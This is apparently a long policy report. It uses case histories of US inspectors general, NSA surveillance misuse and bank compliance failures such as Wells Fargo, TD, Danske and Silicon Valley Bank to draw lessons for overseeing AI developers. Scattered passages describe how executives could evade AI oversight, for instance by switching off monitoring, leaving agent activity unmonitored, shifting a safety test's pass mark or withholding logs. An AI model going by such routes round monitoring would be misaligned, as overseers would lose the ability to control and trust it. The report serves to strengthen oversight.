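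Each time the dispute stalled a review, the attorney general or the deputy attorney general could authorise the release, and in several cases they did. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, objected to this arrangement because it delayed his staff by months and required him to get permission from the people he was supposed to oversee. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress to complain about refusals at the Justice Department and two smaller agencies.

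In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, mostly supported the FBI. It concluded that officials could share protected records for many reviews, such as those that would help them enforce criminal law, but that the words "all records" did not override the specific privacy laws. This position was legally defensible, since courts often let a specific prohibition prevail over a general permission, and grand jury secrecy protects witnesses who may be in danger. But it left the department's own leaders to decide which of the inspector general's reviews qualified.

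Congress settled the six-year dispute in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. The Act gives inspectors general access to agency records despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a limit that expressly mentions inspectors general.

Lawyers for an AI developer would have at least as many grounds for withholding records. They could cite the privacy of people whose conversations appear in usage logs, or confidentiality clauses in contracts with large customers. A bare right to "all records" would invite the same argument, so a law or settlement would have to list the kinds of secrecy it overrides and name someone other than the developer to settle disputes quickly. Horowitz also knew which files the FBI was withholding, whereas an outside evaluator may not know that a log exists and so could not object to being refused it.

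### Staff who misused surveillance tools

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, offers one of the closest parallels to insider misuse of a powerful AI system. Its analysts can search an enormous store of private messages and calls, and the agency records and audits their searches.

In 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency's inspector general how often staff had deliberately misused that surveillance. The reply from the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since January 2003, two open investigations and one allegation that might lead to a third. Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) reports that some staff had spied on spouses, boyfriends or girlfriends, and that nearly all the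 offenders were able to retire before they could be punished.

One employee confessed in 2011, shortly before a lie-detector test, to a search he had made "out of curiosity" in 2004. Another had targeted the phone numbers of nine foreign women. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Surveilling a lover with the push of a button*, the agency found out only because one of the women, his girlfriend, suspected that somebody was listening to her calls and told a friend, who reported it.

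The Center for Public Integrity counted two cases that the letter clearly credited to an audit or other internal check, and five that began with the employees' own admissions. One more began with the friend's tip, and the origin of the other four is unclear. Without the five admissions, only seven cases would have been known.

Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, which could mean that misuse was rare or that the agency caught little of it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because so many of the cases surfaced through confessions, which an effective audit should not need. Half of the incidents dated from 2003 to 2006. Controls may have improved after that, but some later offenders may not have confessed by 2013.

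Every offender on the list also acted alone and against the agency's wishes. A director who wanted to listen to a rival's calls could have presented the search as an official task, and an auditor looking for searches without an official purpose might have approved it. An AI developer's chief executive could similarly hide a forbidden project under an ordinary name.

Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, did better in reviewing the FBI's national security letters, which let the bureau demand telephone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Congress had ordered the review by statute (Fine 2008, *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders*), so he needed nobody's permission to start.

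From 2003 to 2005 the FBI issued more than 143,000 requests of this kind, and its field offices reported only 26 possible violations. Fine's staff reviewed 77 investigative files and found almost as many violations in them as the field offices had reported nationwide. The FBI had not reported any of the violations they found. Paperwork was missing or inadequate in 60% of the files. The staff also found at least 739 "exigent letters", in which the FBI claimed an emergency and asked telephone companies for records immediately, although no statute authorised such letters.

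In its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), the FBI called national security letters indispensable and welcomed Inspector General Glenn Fine's agreement that they were valuable. Fine's staff had not concluded that the FBI's misuse of the letters was criminal. Carelessness seems to explain much of the misuse, and careless people leave more evidence than people who are trying to hide what they did.

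Fine's staff opened the underlying files, which PwC did not have to do at Facebook. An overseer of an AI developer could do the same with a sample of usage logs, if the overseer, not the developer, chose the sample.

The Justice Department published an edited version of its inspector general's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* in 2007 and released further passages in 2016, after The New York Times sued for them. HSBC's customers never received that much information from the bank's monitor.

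### A complaint about the president

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the American intelligence agencies. The officer alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election.

By law, Atkinson had 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible and concerned an urgent matter. He decided that it met both tests and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, who had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Maguire instead consulted the Justice Department. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he did not have to forward the complaint, because the law covered intelligence activities under the director's authority and a president's telephone call with a foreign leader was not one of them.

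This argument had some basis in the text, since Congress had written the law with intelligence agencies in mind. About 70 inspectors general protested that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers and let others overrule an inspector general's judgement about urgency.

On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the committees about a complaint he considered urgent, but he did not send it or tell them what was in it. His letter led the committees to demand the complaint and the press to take up the story, and by the end of the month the White House had released both the complaint and its record of the call. The House of Representatives impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

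In April 2020, President Trump notified Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, because he no longer had full confidence in him. Trump observed the 30-day notice period but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not keep working during it. In response, Congress amended the Inspector General Act in 2022 to require detailed reasons for a removal and restrict the use of leave.

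Atkinson's letter suggests a simple safeguard for AI evaluators, whose reports executives could stall at either of the internal stages that Charnock and colleagues propose. If evaluators had a standing right to tell a named official "I have a serious finding and the company will not let me send it", they could reveal the obstruction without revealing a trade secret. This would work only if the official cared enough to act. The president's opponents controlled the House in 2019 and had strong reason to pursue the letter, but they controlled neither chamber in January 2025.

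### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to AccessWDUN (2025), a news site in Georgia, each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the dismissals covered all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet departments. Agency heads then cut off the dismissed inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group, no president had removed any inspectors general at the start of a term for more than four decades. In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed those he had inherited and later rehired a few.

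Trump had given Congress no notice and no specific reasons. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for both, and eight months later they still had no answer.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* follows the case. Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief within two days, heard full argument in March, and ruled on 24 September 2025. "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

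She nevertheless declined to reinstate them. A court will normally issue such an order only to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and the officials had unlawfully lost at most 30 days in office. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing those 30 days was not irreparable harm, even assuming the Act is constitutional.

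Reyes did not decide whether the officials could get back pay, and she paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to remove other officials. She described the existing limits on that power as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law & Crime. By late July 2026 the docket showed no appeal of her refusal, and both sides were preparing to ask her to decide the case without a trial.

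Reyes's reasoning follows from how Congress wrote the Act. The 30-day notice period protects an overseer only if somebody uses it to object, and in this case Congress did not get the 30 days. The officials might have had a stronger claim to their jobs if the Act had required good cause for removal, but that requirement would have raised a direct constitutional problem.

### The government's constitutional argument

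Article II of the Constitution vests the executive power in the president. The government argues that officials who exercise this power do so on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold the president responsible for their conduct only if the president can dismiss them. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the government in the case before Reyes. Soskin (2025), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, argues that removal at will is the overwhelming default under Article II and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general.

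The argument also has practical force. Inspectors general command investigators who can carry guns and make arrests, and one who abused that position and could not be removed would answer to almost nobody. In 2024 a panel of fellow inspectors general found that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had committed misconduct and recommended that the president consider removing him. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out that Trump could therefore have dismissed him for cause. He was among those who kept their jobs, which is awkward for the government.

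In June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted the core of the government's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling six to three that the president must be free to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law had allowed him to dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice.

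The decision leaves room for dispute about inspectors general. They do not write rules for the public or judge cases, and Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices may not carry executive power. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. The majority also held that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. An inspector general appears to do this when subpoenaing a meal supplier's invoices.

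The Inspector General Act also restricts the president much less than the law struck down in *Slaughter*. The president can remove an inspector general for any reason, after telling Congress the reason and waiting 30 days. The Act's defenders can argue that this leaves presidential control intact and only keeps Congress informed. The government can answer that the president has to keep working for those 30 days with an official he has already decided to dismiss. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, but a notice requirement looks much more likely to survive than a good-cause requirement.

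The justices also did not decide how far the president's power extends to "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official's supervision. Inspectors general appointed by agency heads may well be inferior officers. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, held in a case about the dismissal of the prosecutor Maurene Comey that *Slaughter* does not apply to such officers. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to ABC News' *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*.

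A president on good terms with an AI developer could dismiss any public overseer who troubled it. But Article II does not prevent a company from promising its own overseer security of tenure in a contract.

### Budgets, staff and successors

An administration can also weaken inspectors general without dismissing anyone. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld money that Congress had approved for the inspectors general's shared council, which hosted websites for the National Science Foundation's inspector general and 27 other offices. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) learned that the foundation's inspector general had lost the site where whistleblowers report wrongdoing.

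The White House defended the cut by claiming that inspectors general "have become corrupt, partisan and in some cases, have lied to the public" (Nextgov, *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*, 2025). Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), had already written to demand an explanation. In November the budget office released about $4.3 million, enough to last until the end of January 2026 (E&E News, *White House restores funding for watchdog council*). The senators belonged to the president's party and one chaired the committee that allocates federal spending, which probably influenced the release more than the legal merits did.

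The Federal Housing Finance Agency, a smaller agency that supervises the large mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, came closer to the case in which the suspect controls the overseer's budget. In October 2026, staff of its inspector general wrote to Congress about a plan by the agency's director, Bill Pulte, to cut their budget by more than 60%. They expected to lose 70–80% of their staff and to drop nearly all criminal investigations. The office had earlier handled an inquiry into whether Pulte had improperly obtained the mortgage records of prominent Democrats, and its acting head was asked to step down after he passed the findings to prosecutors. *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, a commentary on the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, calls the cuts retaliation. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

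An AI developer could similarly cut the computing power an evaluator needs to run tests. Funding guaranteed for the evaluator's whole term and held by a third party would prevent this.

Output has fallen since the dismissals. Katz (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, reports that inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, on average. Some of the drop probably has an innocent explanation, because a government shutdown took up six weeks of that period. The count also cannot show whether offices dropped the inquiries that mattered most. (Inspectors general like to cite the money they save per dollar spent, which is a claim for the statistical evidence.)

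The Justice Department's inspector general's office has lost about 17% of its staff during Trump's second term, according to Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar*. Former staff blame fear of retribution as well as buyouts. A spokesman for the office denies that it avoids difficult investigations. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates its lawyers, shrank from 29 people to 16 and opened seven investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with an average of more than 18 a year over the past decade. It received 1,666 complaints, the most since 2005. That office reports to the department's leaders and has no protection comparable to the Inspector General Act. It seems to have been weakened more than the inspector general's office, though two offices are too few to prove that the Act is the reason.

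The choice of successor may do the most lasting damage. The 2022 amendments restrict who can fill a vacancy temporarily, but a president can appoint almost anyone to the permanent post if the Senate agrees. Trump replaced the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs with Cheryl Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the department's head. A former adviser may investigate her old boss fairly, but whistleblowers have to decide whether to trust her before they know whether she will.

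Formal status is a poor guide to how an inspector general will behave. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, from the newsletter Executive Functions, contrasts two inspectors general at the Department of Defense. Steven Stebbins, who was only acting in the role, investigated how the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had shared details of a planned military strike in a group chat. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the inquiry. His Senate-confirmed successor had been a political appointee in Trump's first term and did not appear to be under similar pressure to examine American strikes on boats. It concludes that much of what an inspector general can do depends on backing from Congress. An AI overseer would benefit from having more than one outside body that can request an inquiry.

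### Proposals for repair

Inspectors general have their own problems with accountability. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reported in June that Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, had found flaws in the system for overseeing them. Former leaders of the council proposed reforms to it in September, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*. A bill in the House would instead abolish the council and move its work into the president's own office. Fifteen former inspectors general oppose the bill in a letter published as POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*. The critics of inspectors general are right that somebody should be able to discipline a bad one, but it is hard to find a body for the job that inspectors general don't also investigate.

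Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in the *Administrative Law Review*'s online journal, offer options for protecting inspectors general at the federal, state and local levels. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* discusses the more radical idea of taking them out of the president's control altogether. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term.

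Moving inspectors general to Congress would have drawbacks. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the head of the Government Accountability Office may not carry out the laws, because Congress can remove him. Inspectors general who worked for Congress could probably still audit and report, but they might lose their criminal investigators and would no longer work inside the agencies they oversee. Agency staff might also see them as investigators for a rival branch, and the executive branch would have new grounds to withhold records from them.

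## Case histories of bank compliance officers and resident examiners

Because a bank can dismiss its compliance officers, regulators have written rules to protect the job and placed their own examiners inside the largest banks. Several banks still had enormous scandals under these rules, and in most of them somebody inside noticed the problem years before the bank dealt with it.

### The three lines

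Most large banks divide the work of controlling risk into "three lines". The staff who open accounts and make loans are the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Compliance and risk-management staff are the second line. They advise the business, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors rather than to executives.

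When a café deposits too much cash, the manager of its bank branch should be the first to ask questions. If he doesn't, the compliance department's software should flag the account for an analyst. Months later, an internal auditor might pull 50 flagged accounts and check whether the analysts had good reasons for closing each case.

The third line, internal audit, exists because directors usually know much less about the company than executives do. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most outside directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them, which may be only what the executives think the board wants to hear. Internal auditors tell the board how far it can trust those reports.

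In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that they blurred responsibility, and that compliance staff lacked the status to challenge people who brought in money. Three layers of checking can be weaker than one if the staff in each layer assume that another will catch the problem.

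### What makes the job independent on paper

The usual safeguards for compliance officers come from the Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005). The committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, has no legal power, but national regulators have built much of its advice into their own rules. It says a bank should give its compliance function formal status and put one senior person in charge of it. Compliance staff should not have other duties that conflict with their compliance work. They should be able to speak to any employee and see any record they need on their own initiative, and to go directly to the board without going through executives. The bank should also tell its supervisor when the head of compliance leaves, and why. AI developers could easily adopt this last recommendation for their heads of safety.

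The committee's advice on pay would transfer less well to AI developers. The committee warns against tying compliance officers' pay to the profits of the business line they oversee, but generally accepts bonuses tied to the results of the whole bank. An AI developer's employees can hold most of their wealth in company shares. A safety officer whose findings delayed a major release might lose more from a fall in the share price than from a missed bonus.

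American law also requires each bank to have internal controls against money laundering, independent testing of those controls, and a named person responsible for them, according to eCFR's *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks*. The bank's board must choose this person, according to FFIEC's *BSA Compliance Officer*, a chapter of the manual that American bank examiners share. Under FFIEC's *BSA Compliance Officer Examination Procedures*, examiners then check whether the officer has enough authority, independence, resources and competence, and confirm that the officer regularly updates the board.

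The officer must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not warn the customer. The bank must also tell its board about these reports. If the suspect is a director or senior executive, however, the bank must not tell the suspect and must inform only the directors who are not under suspicion.

Britain has put more weight on personal responsibility. Since 2016 the heads of a bank's main activities, including its chief executive and head of compliance, have needed a regulator's approval to take up their jobs. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, for example, they fined a former technology chief of the bank TSB over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.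 An AI developer could similarly make one executive responsible for keeping usage logs complete.

### Wells Fargo: a division that policed itself

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, pressed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, under the slogan "eight is great", meaning eight products per household. Staff who could not meet their targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for, sometimes with forged signatures or invented email addresses. The bank later estimated that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million such accounts.

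In 2004, one of the bank's own investigators reported that sales misconduct cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator suggested that the bank reduce or drop its sales targets, but the bank kept them until 2016.

In 2017 Wells Fargo's independent directors published an investigation that blamed much of the delay on the bank's structure, which let each division run itself. The most important part of the bank's second line was the risk officer in its retail division, the Community Bank. That officer was supposed to question the division's sales but reported mainly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt. The central risk department had little authority over the division and tended to defer to it.

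Management could also decide how much misconduct the bank would find. The Community Bank used software to look for suspicious patterns in employees' sales. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, the division for some time investigated only the most extreme cases, roughly one employee in 2,000. In a workforce of 100,000, a rule that selects that share would produce 50 cases however common the misconduct was. An AI developer that monitors its own staff's use of models has to set a similar threshold, and an overseer should be able to see and change it.

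Wells Fargo's board learned only in September 2016, from the settlement with regulators, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales misconduct. Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of its retail bank, later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. She admitted that she had left out of a 2015 report how many employees the bank had dismissed and how few it had investigated. Internal audit, the third line of defense, also performed badly. In January 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank's former chief auditor $7 million. He had direct access to the board, which is the main safeguard in every version of the three lines model.

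### TD Bank: a budget that did not grow

In October 2024 the American arm of TD, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate programme against it. It agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said the bank required departments to keep their budgets level from year to year, a rule known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank's profits and risks grew, but it spent less on American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018.

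Most of the damage came from transactions the bank did not check. For years it added no new tests to its monitoring software and excluded entire categories of payment, including most cheques. From 2018 to early 2024, it did not automatically monitor about 92% of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The leader of one network gave branch employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

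TD's internal auditors and its regulators had repeatedly pointed out the weaknesses in its monitoring. Branch staff noticed too, and when one employee asked how a customer's activity could not be money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". The bank had appointed the compliance officer required by law, who could not buy better software without money from the executives who had set the spending limit.

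A regulator could have measured this failure by asking what share of transactions the software covered, without identifying any launderers. The equivalent figure would be useful at an AI developer. If automatic monitoring covers only 8% of what staff and agents do with unreleased models, an overseer should know that before being reassured by a short list of alerts.

### Danske Bank: warnings to headquarters

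Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired a branch in Estonia in 2007. Most of the branch's profits came from customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states. By 2015, about €200 billion had passed through these customers' accounts, and a large part of it was suspicious.

The Russian central bank passed on a warning about Danske Bank's Estonian branch in 2007. The following year Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic banks onto the group's computer system because it would have cost too much. The branch kept its own system, with many records in Estonian or Russian, so compliance staff in Copenhagen could not easily check customers for themselves and relied on the branch's assurances that its controls were sound.

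In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading unit, emailed senior managers in Copenhagen. He had noticed that a customer company declared little or no business in its British accounts while moving large sums through the branch. He accused the branch of knowingly dealing with criminals. Internal auditors travelled to Estonia early in 2014 and largely confirmed his concerns.

The executives hired consultants to review the branch's procedures and decided to wind down the foreign business, but the wind-down took until early 2016. They dropped a fuller investigation of the customers and staff, and they did not take Wilkinson's report to the police. He left in 2014 and signed a confidentiality agreement. The public learned the scale of the affair from journalists and then from a 2018 report by a law firm Danske had hired. The firm concluded that the chairman and chief executive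 had not breached their legal duties. Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in an American court in 2022.

Wilkinson wrote to senior people, gave evidence and repeated his warnings, as most internal reporting policies ask. The auditors agreed with him, but the managers who received his complaint also ran the bank that profited from the branch. A complaint about an AI developer's leaders would need to reach somebody outside management at the same time as it reached management.

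### Personal liability for compliance officers

MoneyGram sends money between people who often have no bank account. In the 2000s, fraudsters persuaded thousands of Americans, many of them elderly, to send cash through its outlets to pay for prizes that did not exist or to help relatives who were supposedly in trouble. Some outlet owners took part in the fraud. Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's chief compliance officer until 2008, had the authority to cut off those outlets.

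In 2014 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury office that collects reports of suspicious transactions, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally. It alleged that his fraud department had identified outlets with many complaints and that he had left them open. The sales department objected to a proposed policy for closing the worst outlets, and the policy was never adopted. Staff who filed reports with the Treasury did not receive the fraud department's data. Haider argued that the law allowed such penalties only against companies, but in 2016 a federal judge disagreed. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work at money-transfer companies, and accepted responsibility for several of the failures.

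Compliance officers objected that cases like this would drive good people out. An officer rarely controls the budget, and an investigator working in hindsight can find a missed warning in almost any file. Capable candidates might therefore avoid the riskiest companies, which need them most. Those who stay might report every oddity to protect themselves, making the serious cases harder to find. Supporters of personal penalties answer that Haider had the power to act and did not use it. They add that the threat of a penalty strengthens an honest officer, who can tell the sales department that an outlet must close.

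The supporters are probably right about Haider, since the allegations concerned decisions within his control. The objection is much stronger for an officer in TD's position, whose superiors limited the budget. If liability depended on who had the power to decide, as the British rules intend, it would reach the executive who refused the money as well as the compliance officer. It is hard to know how many good candidates the MoneyGram case deterred, because there is no record of people who chose not to apply.

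A case at the British bank Barclays shows both the promise and the weakness of applying such rules to a chief executive. In 2016 someone sent the bank anonymous letters criticising a senior recruit and the part that Jes Staley, the chief executive, had played in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security team to identify the writer of one of them. He stopped when colleagues told him this was improper, but tried again a month later, mistakenly believing the objection had lapsed. The security team then sought help from American law enforcement but never identified the writer.

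The board learned of this only in early 2017, after an employee raised a concern. In 2018 regulators fined Staley about £640,000 and the bank cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. Colleagues had stopped the chief executive once, but the security staff still worked for him. At an AI developer, security staff could use a model to search all employees' messages overnight.

### How resident examiners work

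Resident examiners at the largest American banks work in teams, often from the bank's offices. They read internal management reports, question executives and test samples of loans or risk calculations. Federal law gives them access to all of the bank's affairs, and the bank cannot refuse them the way a company can refuse an invited evaluator.

Banks need examiners on the inside because a bank's risk of failure, unlike a factory's pollution, cannot be measured from outside, Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). Rules therefore apply to things that regulators can measure, such as the capital a bank holds to absorb losses, and a bank can obey all of them while becoming riskier. For instance, when regulators required banks to hold capital against credit lines of more than a year, many banks offered lines that lasted just under a year. Examiners are there to notice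 such practices. AI developers present a similar problem, because a company can pass every prescribed test while its leaders use a model in ways that no test covers.

When examiners find a weakness, they can send the bank a written notice to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention". The notice has no immediate consequences. If the bank does nothing, examiners can lower its rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance costs. Examiners can also recommend a formal order or a fine. Tarullo adds that banks become noticeably more diligent when they want permission for a merger.

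### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed current and former staff and described a culture of deference. Examiners depended on the banks for information and avoided confrontation for fear of losing access to it. Inside the New York Fed, staff hesitated to speak until they knew what their superiors thought, and the search for consensus weakened strong findings. One interviewee claimed to have seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

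Beim recommended hiring people who would think independently and speak up, even if some of them proved disruptive. The New York Fed never formally adopted the draft, and the public saw it only after a commission investigating the crisis obtained it.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with bank compliance experience, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften this finding, and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her about seven months into the job and said the decision was based on performance.

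Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life broadcast parts of them. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank "legal but shady". The team planned to challenge Goldman about it but asked only mild questions at the meeting. Goldman denied wrongdoing, and the New York Fed rejected the allegations.

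The recordings are unusually direct evidence, because accounts of supervision usually rely on memory. But they cover one team over a few months, and an employee in a dispute with her employer chose what to record. They also cannot show whether a tougher meeting would have changed anything at Goldman. Segarra sued, but the courts held that the law protecting bank whistleblowers did not cover her, partly because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a binding regulation. Many commitments by AI developers are also voluntary, so an evaluator who reported a breach of one could face the same difficulty.

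Wells Fargo's resident examiners also missed an early chance. In 2010 they learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints connected with sales incentives. They asked Tolstedt about these, and she told them that the bank encouraged complaints and dealt with them properly. An internal review in 2017 found no sign that the examiners then asked to see the evidence.

### Silicon Valley Bank: many findings, little action

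Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and quadrupled in size within a few years. Insurance covered only 6% of its deposits, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

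The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a critical review of its own work seven weeks later. Its supervisors had not appreciated how dangerous the bank had become and had not acted forcefully on the weaknesses they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. In 2022, supervisors had begun drafting a formal agreement to make the bank fix some of them, but they were still working on it when the bank collapsed.

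Tarullo sees a glaring warning in how managers responded when the bank's own models showed that it was taking too much risk. They changed the models' assumptions and left the bank's investments alone, and supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. An AI developer could similarly keep changing the pass mark on a safety test until its model passes, so an overseer would need to see earlier versions of the test as well as the final result.

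### Why examiners hold back

Tarullo was a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017, so he is partly judging a system he helped run. He doubts the simplest account of capture, in which examiners go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. Banks presumably want to hire rigorous people, and some research on examiners' careers supports his doubt. He puts more weight on examiners' prospects within their own agency.

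Suppose an examiner suspects that a bank's bond portfolio is dangerous, but her superiors have told staff to concentrate on cybersecurity and property loans. If she pursues the bonds, she has less time for those priorities, and her superiors may overrule her. The bank may hear about that and stop listening to her. If she keeps to the priorities and the bank fails years later, she can at least show that she followed instructions. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they generally told him that a future failure seemed unlikely, whereas displeasing their superiors had immediate consequences.

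A longer checklist does not necessarily make bank supervision stricter. It can leave examiners no time to look for anything unexpected, even when their leaders want them to be tough. Examiners may also pester banks about trivial faults to prove that they have covered each item. People designing an AI overseer's work plan would also be tempted to rely on a long checklist, because it is easy to verify that each item was done.

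Most complaints about examiners are that they ask too much, because a bank can take those complaints to the agency or to a friendly member of Congress. When an examiner asks too little, nobody outside knows, and the harm may take years to appear. This explanation fits the New York and Silicon Valley cases well, though Tarullo bases it partly on conversations and says the evidence on why those supervisors acted slowly is incomplete. He also thinks supervision has made banks safer overall.

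Leaders can also weaken supervision without changing a rule. Under President Trump's second-term appointees, the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%, and regulators told examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than banks' processes. A large bank can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls receive a deficient rating. Some of these changes respond to fair complaints about petty findings. But Wells Fargo and TD were financially sound while their controls failed, so an examiner who looked only at their finances would have found little wrong.

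Tarullo would set deadlines for deciding whether to escalate a finding, so that there is a record of who delayed. He is sceptical of paying examiners bonuses linked to the bank's share price, because the market cannot react to undisclosed problems. His most ambitious proposal is an AI system that would search confidential bank data for unusual risks. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record what they did. This might help an examiner raise an unwelcome subject, since she would not have to be the first to mention it, but her superiors could still tell her to close the case.

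### Internal audit for AI developers

Schuett proposes that each frontier developer set up an internal audit team, the "third line" that banks already have, to check whether the company's risk management works, from the accuracy of its safety tests to its protection against theft. The team would report to the board, usually through a committee of directors. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have one. He points to OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett thinks the episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows, but he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

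*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible scope of an audit into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Theft of the model; new ways around the safeguards soon after the audit |
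| System | Access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | How dangerous the model is, and whether the company should have released it |
| Governance | Who can approve a release or override a control, and what the board learns | Whether the technical controls work in practice |

An auditor worried about a developer's leaders would probably learn most by combining evidence from the system and governance levels. Governance records might show that only two executives can switch off monitoring, and system logs would show whether either had done so. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data theft in 2017. It had written procedures for fixing security flaws, but had not fixed the one that the thieves used.

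Professional standards say that internal auditors should have unrestricted access to records, staff and property. Gomez and colleagues hesitate to apply this fully to an AI developer, because a stolen model could do great harm. They prefer arrangements such as sealed rooms, time limits and recorded sessions. If a company refuses technical access even on these terms, they say the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check. That is honest, but it leaves the company to decide which records are too sensitive, and an executive with something to hide could cite security as the reason for refusing.

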